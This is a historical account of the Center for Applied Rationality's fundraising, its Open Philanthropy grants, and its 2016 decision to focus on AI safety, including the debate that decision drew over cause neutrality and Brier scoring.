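Each winter from 2012 to 2015, CFAR asked its supporters to make up the difference, usually through a matching drive in which a few donors promised to match what others gave, up to a limit. One reader noted that the drive of 2013 to 2014 had reached its target of $150,000. For the next drive, twelve people offered $120,000 in matching funds, so it would raise $240,000 if fully matched. That was less than the $279,000 by which the cost of basic operations had exceeded the workshop surplus in 2014.

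Four days before the January 31, 2015 deadline, donors had given about a third of the target. Salamon appealed for help on LessWrong and promised to post at least two pieces on unpublished techniques if the drive succeeded. With less than four hours left, the total had reached $100,800. She counted a full year of payments for each monthly pledge, so some of that money would come later.

A reader asked whether the slow start meant that people now thought CFAR was less effective. Salamon answered that much of the previous year's money had come from a few large gifts, that many people gave at the end, and that some donors had probably helped more when CFAR was younger and more fragile. In *Waiting to donate*, someone who had attended several CFAR events wrote that its drives typically raised almost nothing for the first 80 percent of the time. The drive they were discussing had raised $2,523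 of a $250,000 target by December 15. The lateness of the donations in January 2015 was therefore only weak evidence that supporters had lost confidence, though CFAR had also set a lower target than the year before.

One donor, an undergraduate, gave $180 that would otherwise have gone to a charity such as the Against Malaria Foundation. The student estimated that CFAR needed about $400,000 a year in donations, which could save 80 lives if given to a good charity that saved one for every $5,000. The student doubted that CFAR would save 80 lives in the next year but was sure it would save more than 800 over a decade. The student also argued that other people would keep the malaria charity going, while CFAR might close without donations like this one. The estimate gives a useful standard for judging CFAR, but the student offered no evidence that CFAR would meet it.

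Some readers were not persuaded. One advised against donating until CFAR published its randomized trials. Another argued that teaching "the Silicon Valley elite" was a strange way to reduce irrationality, since most of it comes from people who have never learned the basics or are too poor and busy to use them. This reader wrote that if CFAR really wanted to "propagandize the kind of worldview that leads to taking MIRI seriously", it should say so. Someone else replied that it was better to train people to think well, because CFAR could learn from any who ended up disagreeing with it.

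In her case for donating, Salamon wrote that better thinking had been one of the main causes of progress, and would matter even more if humanity faced unusually difficult existential risks. Donors could accept this whatever they thought about AI, and see CFAR as a general school. But the argument gave CFAR a reason to prefer students who would work on those risks.

### A plan to add a thousand alumni

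CFAR was short of money again in December 2015. It expected to end the year about $30,000 down, and said that in the previous eight months it had been unable to afford at least three people it wanted to hire. It hoped to become largely or even entirely self-supporting in 2016 by selling far more workshop places.

To manage this growth, CFAR split its staff into two teams. Pete Michaud, its new managing director, would run CFAR Core, which handled workshops and operations. Salamon would lead CFAR Labs, which would work out which skills mattered most and how to teach them. Until then, the same people had designed classes, admitted participants and done the accounts.

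CFAR planned to add about 1,000 alumni in 2016, nearly ten times the usual number. Most workshops had around 32 participants, so this would have required about 31 workshops, compared with four in 2015. CFAR also meant to make the workshops larger, but even with 60 people in each it would have needed 17. Michaud wrote that the plan depended mainly on whether CFAR could hire an excellent salesperson or sales team. Otherwise it would have to grow much more slowly, through its mentorship training and other community programs.

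CFAR fell far short of the target. Its website gave a total of 909 workshop alumni in July 2017, fewer than it had planned to add in 2016 alone. At the end of 2014, CFAR had counted 550 alumni, including the 90 from SPARC. It had therefore added about 360 people in two and a half years, or about 450 if the later figure left out SPARC students.

### Open Philanthropy's million dollars

Part of the reason may be that CFAR found another source of funding. In July 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it $1,035,000 over two years, including the $120,000 for EuroSPARC. CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones*, a document for the grant, says that without the money the staff would concentrate on expanding the workshops, and senior staff would spend much of their time selling places. One purpose of the grant was to free them from this work.

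The largest part was $360,000 a year for organizational improvements, which CFAR would use to raise salaries, hire an executive assistant and someone to handle operations, and pay outsiders to do its accounting. Another $47,500 a year was for the other half of the logistics manager position it shared with SPARC, and $100,000 in the first year was for workshop scholarships. Leaving out EuroSPARC, the first year's funding came to $507,500, about as much as CFAR's basic operations had cost in all of 2014. Seven months earlier, CFAR had told readers that a large majority of its funding came from small donors.

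Open Philanthropy funded CFAR but wrote that CFAR's management and operations were "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". It had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years, with the Summer Fellows Program as a possible exception. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without experience in AI or machine learning, and it thought the field needed more people with that experience.

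It paid anyway because it shared CFAR's values and thought CFAR had already helped talented people move into work on problems such as AI risk. It cited FLI, the Summer Fellows Program and Wave, a company that makes it cheaper to send money abroad, whose founder said CFAR had influenced its success. It also understood that CFAR was short of money, and hoped the grant would help CFAR become better run. CFAR's 2015 winter fundraiser had gone badly and left almost no reserves.

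One of these reasons had weakened by the time Open Philanthropy, CFAR's biggest funder, published its explanation. When it decided on the grant, it had guessed that helping MIRI recruit researchers, which was CFAR's clearest recruitment success, might be quite valuable. After evaluating MIRI, it gave a "substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it was still very unsure.

Many of the milestones were administrative. Within six months CFAR was to produce up-to-date financial reports, clean up its donor database and send supporters regular news. Within a year it was to give each employee a clearly defined role and automate much of its handling of participants. CFAR consulted MIRI, which had been through a similar process, about which milestones to choose. CFAR expected to reach 80 percent of them with the grant and about 15 percent without it.

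CFAR also promised to develop measures of its effects within six months and publish them within a year. These would cover participants' satisfaction, their personal effectiveness, and how often they changed their plans to do more good. Open Philanthropy was most interested in the changes of plan. It was paying for workshops partly in the hope that participants would take jobs reducing global catastrophic risks, join effective altruist organizations, or do other valuable work as scientists or entrepreneurs.

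In January 2018 Open Philanthropy reported that CFAR had largely met its milestones for organizational improvement and gave it another $1,000,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy planned to judge this grant mainly by whether CFAR could show that its programs had changed people's careers.

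## The December 2016 announcement of a focus on AI safety

Before December 2016, CFAR publicly left open which causes its students should work on. In 2013 it hoped they would improve the world but did not say how. On January 2, 2016, Salamon wrote in *Why CFAR's Mission?* that CFAR had to stay focused on "high impact pathways, whatever those turn out to be". That December, she described its aim as "explicitly AI Safety".

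### The mission in January 2016

Salamon defined the mission as improving the thinking of the people "most likely to actually usefully impact the world". She used an example about sweeping floors to explain why she put thinking ahead of general competence. Someone with one floor to sweep should hire a good sweeper. Someone with 250 floors needs an energetic sweeper who notices what works and gets faster. With 10²⁵ floors, neither would be enough, and someone would have to invent a completely new method, which would require accurate beliefs. She thought AI risk was like the third case, and that people who brought only altruism and competence to it might affect it at random.

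A reader, Alyssa Vance, mostly agreed but asked for examples of problems that CFAR's students had solved by reasoning better. Salamon listed small ones, such as estimating how many minutes they would spend commuting in a year. For larger problems, she said there was "not much to point to as yet". Some alumni were running startups or doing research for MIRI, but she knew of no notable discoveries.

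She also promised that CFAR would not "propagandize for particular pre-set answers" or use emotional appeals to promote a cause. But she wrote in the same post that CFAR Labs, one of its two new teams, would work mainly with people in a position to affect existential risk. This was partly because it was easier to tell whether the Summer Fellows Program had helped AI safety research than whether an ordinary workshop had benefited the world.

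### The argument of December 3

On December 3, Salamon (2016) announced the new mission in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. She wrote that if someone eventually invented general artificial intelligence, it would be "an enormously big deal", a view roughly in line with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She argued that AI safety suffered less from a shortage of supporters than from poor "collective epistemology", meaning how well people reason together. She concluded that CFAR should improve the thinking of the fairly small groups working on existential risk and help them think together.

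The second step explains why Salamon wanted a school and not a publicity campaign. She wrote that making AI safe was a research problem and that nobody yet had opinions others could simply copy. Her conclusion also depends on CFAR being able to improve people's reasoning, which its own studies had not shown. Salamon did not defend the first step enough in the post. When a reader asked why CFAR had chosen AI over nuclear war or totalitarian governments, she answered that she was working on a post about this.

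She named three groups that CFAR had been focusing on:

- graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem and wanted to think better
- students and others in effective altruism who were choosing careers
- "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works, even in areas as confusing as AI safety

CFAR would continue its ordinary workshops, at least for the time being, but would put more emphasis on programs for particular groups. Salamon said she wanted to keep the workshops because she valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and because CFAR still needed the income.

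CFAR held an open house that evening, and after talking to the guests Salamon added a clarification. CFAR would still invest in the wider community and, if it had the money, would run "explore" workshops to fill gaps in what it knew about rationality. It would not plan all of these by working backward from AI safety, because she thought play was a source of new techniques.

The clarification also caused some confusion, because it opened by calling the aim "explicitly AI Safety". In the comments on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, one reader pointed out that the original post had never quite said this. Another had misread the title as "CFAR's new focus: AI safety" and noticed only when someone mentioned it. Salamon deleted the clarification and linked to two longer documents instead.

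### Brier boosting

Salamon contrasted two ways of influencing a field. "Signal boosting" means getting more people to hear and adopt one's current opinions. CFAR would do "Brier boosting", which means spreading general thinking skills so that people reach more accurate opinions of their own.

The name comes from the Brier score, which measures how accurate a forecast was. The score is (forecast − outcome)², where the forecast is a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who gives rain a 70 percent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

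Commenter Jonah Sinick pointed out that lower Brier scores are better, so "boosting" them sounds like making forecasts worse. Another reader did not mind the wording, since programmers talk about boosting a bug from priority 3 to priority 1.

Sinick's other objection was about small probabilities. He imagined four people forecasting an event that then happens. The table compares their Brier scores with their logarithmic scores, which are the negative natural logarithm of the probability each person gave. Lower scores are better on both.

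| Probability given to the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 13.82 |

The first two forecasts are nearly the same, and the last two differ by a factor of ten thousand. Yet the Brier scores differ by 0.11 between the first two and only 0.02 between the last two. The logarithmic score gives the larger gap to the last two, as most people would expect. This matters for existential risk, where people can disagree about whether a disaster has one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

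The Brier score also depends on how a person phrases a forecast. Someone who gives a basketball player a 90 percent chance of making each of three free throws scores 0.03 in total if all three go in. Someone who gives a 72.9 percent chance to all three going in has made an equivalent prediction but scores 0.073. Both get 0.32 on the logarithmic score.

Andrew Critch, who posted as Academian, agreed that the logarithmic score was better and suggested "signal filtering" or "signal vetting" as names. CFAR could meet these complaints about the label by changing it. Vance had a more basic worry that people around CFAR practiced judging ideas much more than having them. Better scores do not help with a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Vance gave the example of a friend who had proposed founding a country in Antarctica by melting the ice with nuclear power plants. Vance thought the idea was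 stupid, but about six months later the same friend came up with a profitable business. Salamon said she would consider Vance's point.

### What CFAR would keep of cause neutrality

In the following days, several people told Salamon that they too thought AI safety was extremely important, and that this was why CFAR should stay neutral. They argued that a neutral CFAR could attract people who would be wary of an organization focused on AI. She replied on December 12 in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (Salamon, 2016), which distinguished the parts of cause neutrality that CFAR could keep from those it would give up.

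The choice of cause would affect whom CFAR taught. With AI safety as its focus, it would look for people who could do more for the field if they reasoned better, and who could learn from CFAR. It was too small to serve every use of rationality equally. It also would not pretend to be neutral to attract people who distrusted its views.

The cause was not supposed to affect how CFAR treated people once they came. CFAR would give students all the information they would want, including information the staff thought might lead them to the wrong conclusion. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint and let them develop their own values and arguments. It would avoid any method that would work less well if students knew how it worked.

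One reader illustrated the first promise with a libertarian who asks a social democrat about government policy. The social democrat could give him only the evidence for her side, everything relevant she knows, or whatever he would find credible given his starting views. The reader took Salamon to be promising the second or even the third, and the reply on CFAR's behalf was that it would "seriously attempt this".

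The promise about methods is the most demanding, and CFAR's conduct can be tested against it. The internal double crux sessions on AI risk probably fail that test, because students might well have been harder to persuade if they had known that Salamon featured the sessions largely for their persuasiveness.

CFAR had also put a new mission statement on its website a few days before the follow-up. *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* (2016) drew mixed reactions. Some readers welcomed the openness, while one listed nine pieces of jargon from the first few paragraphs. Another complaint was that the document read more like Salamon's reflections on CFAR's identity than a mission statement. A reader also asked for evidence that the people CFAR trained were "in an unusually good position to help the world", compared with equally intelligent people in rich countries.

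### Objections and replies

A lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended a minicamp in 2011 made the fullest case against the change. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's official policy was that AI risk mattered most, and its staff worked and socialized mainly with people who agreed, they would face "an enormous temptation" to find and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported this view. Outsiders would also find it hard to check CFAR's results, because only technical experts could say whether anyone had reduced AI risk, whereas people working on global warming can look at the temperature. If CFAR trained those experts, few of them might remain willing to accuse it of failing.

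The lawyer was happy for CFAR to give AI researchers their own seminars, perhaps two a quarter alongside two for the public. But the lawyer thought that if CFAR devoted all of its work to AI safety, rather than half, it would lose the techniques that people with other interests might invent, and that this would increase AI risk.

Someone replied that coordination mattered more than the number of seminars. If everyone around CFAR knew that everyone else was committed to AI safety, they could make plans that relied on each other, which they could not do while CFAR presented itself as roughly neutral. Dropping neutrality might also convince others to take the cause seriously. These benefits are a reason to accept the temptation, but they do not remove it, which Salamon's promises were meant to do. Her later account suggests that the lawyer was right about the pressure, but that it began before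 the announcement, no later than the Summer Fellows Program in 2015.

Other readers doubted that AI experts needed CFAR's help. One argued that people who had mastered a hard subject must already be fairly rational. The same reader wrote that if AI safety needed more philosophy, AI experts should work with philosophers, as doctors do in medical ethics.

In reply, another reader told a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Kahneman and some colleagues expected to finish writing a textbook on judgment in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had given up, and that none had finished in under seven years. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The story shows that experts can fail to apply what they know. Someone else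 pointed out that it is also discouraging for teachers of rationality, since Kahneman knew more about this error than almost anyone and still made it.

CFAR also risked losing students. One reader described its role in bringing people to the San Francisco area as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk", and expected this to be harder now. The reply was that the change might be an improvement if the people who still came were more relevant to AI safety. That makes sense for a recruiter, but it does not help someone like the participant who enjoyed the May workshop and was willing to go partly because CFAR was, or at least pretended to be, separate from MIRI. This participant was very skeptical of much of MIRI's work on AI but open to being convinced.

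The same participant was embarrassed to be linked to AI safety at all. They most feared that friends would respond, "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Another reader thought the link between rationality and AI safety could hurt or help reputations, and considered it only a mild negative.

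That reader preferred two organizations. CFAR would keep its name and go on teaching rationality for its own sake, and a new group would improve reasoning about AI. Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in much the same way. Salamon called the idea interesting but guessed that there was not enough money or staff to run a good separate rationality organization. The reader thought there would be enough of both within a few years and that splitting might be easier if it happened early. Appearances were also a concern, because people might suspect a hidden purpose in any class that an AI safety organization ran, even if CFAR's staff taught rationality sincerely.

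The lawyer expected to stop giving to CFAR, and another donor did stop. The second donor had already held back over the years because CFAR seemed biased toward certain causes, and now would not give "even 1 cent", but offered to give more than before to anyone who started a neutral organization. Both called their gifts modest, and CFAR could afford to lose them because it had a two-year grant from Open Philanthropy, made that July. Another reader said they would keep donating. Losing small donors would have been a greater risk a year earlier, when most of CFAR's money came from them.

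### A new purpose or an old one

One commenter suspected that AI had been CFAR's "endgame all along", and that CFAR had waited to say so until it had "a base of people who like them". On December 3, Salamon left open whether the focus on AI safety was new, promising to discuss later "the extent to which it is in fact a change".

The blogger Ozy Brennan criticized the decision, comparing it to a hypothetical GiveWell-founded rationality organization deciding to focus on deworming children in poor countries. Brennan granted that if CFAR already had this goal, it was better to be honest about it.

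A LessWrong member who had talked with Salamon replied that the analogy left out the history. According to this member, Salamon had wanted from the beginning to build something that would help with AI risk, while also sincerely believing that rationality was valuable in general. She had not founded CFAR first and then looked for the best cause. The member recalled CFAR telling an effective altruism conference in 2014 that it sought people with some mix of rationality, altruism and competence, hoping they would pick up these qualities from one another. On this view, the announcement narrowed an existing plan. Though supportive, the member also found it "deeply sad" that no truly neutral organization existed.

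Critch supported the announcement "whole-heartedly" but saw it as a change. He thought CFAR had gained breadth from being "fairly generalist", and that it was time to trade some of that breadth for more direct influence on AI risk.

In a footnote to the December 12 post, Salamon wrote that Julia Galef and Valentine Smith had joined in 2012 "with the intention to create a cause-neutral rationality organization", and that she had "goofed this up" with them in particular. She blamed her mistakes mostly on poor planning, comparing them to telling a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then not doing it.

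The announcement mostly made public a priority Salamon had held since 2011, but it replaced the purpose that two of the other three founders had signed up for. The suspicious commenter was partly right, because AI had been Salamon's motive all along. But a plan to hide that motive fits the evidence poorly, since she had written openly about existential risk in 2011 and again in January 2016. Anyone who read her posts could have known what she cared about most, though a student who saw only the workshop might not have.

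### What followed

Salamon took over from Galef as president in 2016, according to the EA Forum. Pete Michaud already ran workshops and operations under the December 2015 plan. In the comments on the announcement, Salamon wrote that Galef would launch a small spinoff called Convergence to arrange Double Crux conversations between effective altruists and people in fields such as technology and academia. CFAR would house Convergence at first, but the spinoff would take no position on AI. This suited Galef, who had wanted a neutral organization, though Salamon did not say whether Galef stepped down because of the new mission.

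CFAR had already begun holding events for people in AI. In December 2016 a reader asked about the results of two of them, "CFAR for ML Researchers" and the "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy". The first may be the workshop that the Future of Life Institute had funded. CFAR later taught workshops on AI risk for computer scientists.

CFAR did not become purely an AI safety organization. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), posted on LessWrong that December, CFAR's staff invited questions on topics including why they did a lot of recruiting and education for AI alignment research and "wouldn't be happy doing only that".

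Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes CFAR as active on a smaller scale, with workshops resuming in 2025 after a break. Salamon also discussed the new workshops in CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post. In 2026, CFAR's *Mission* page described a mostly remote organization with about eight part-time curriculum developers. The page lists AI, bioengineered weapons and climate change as problems that human intelligence will create, and gives AI no special priority. CFAR now aims to provide "an arena where rationality geeks can come trade notes" about how their minds work.
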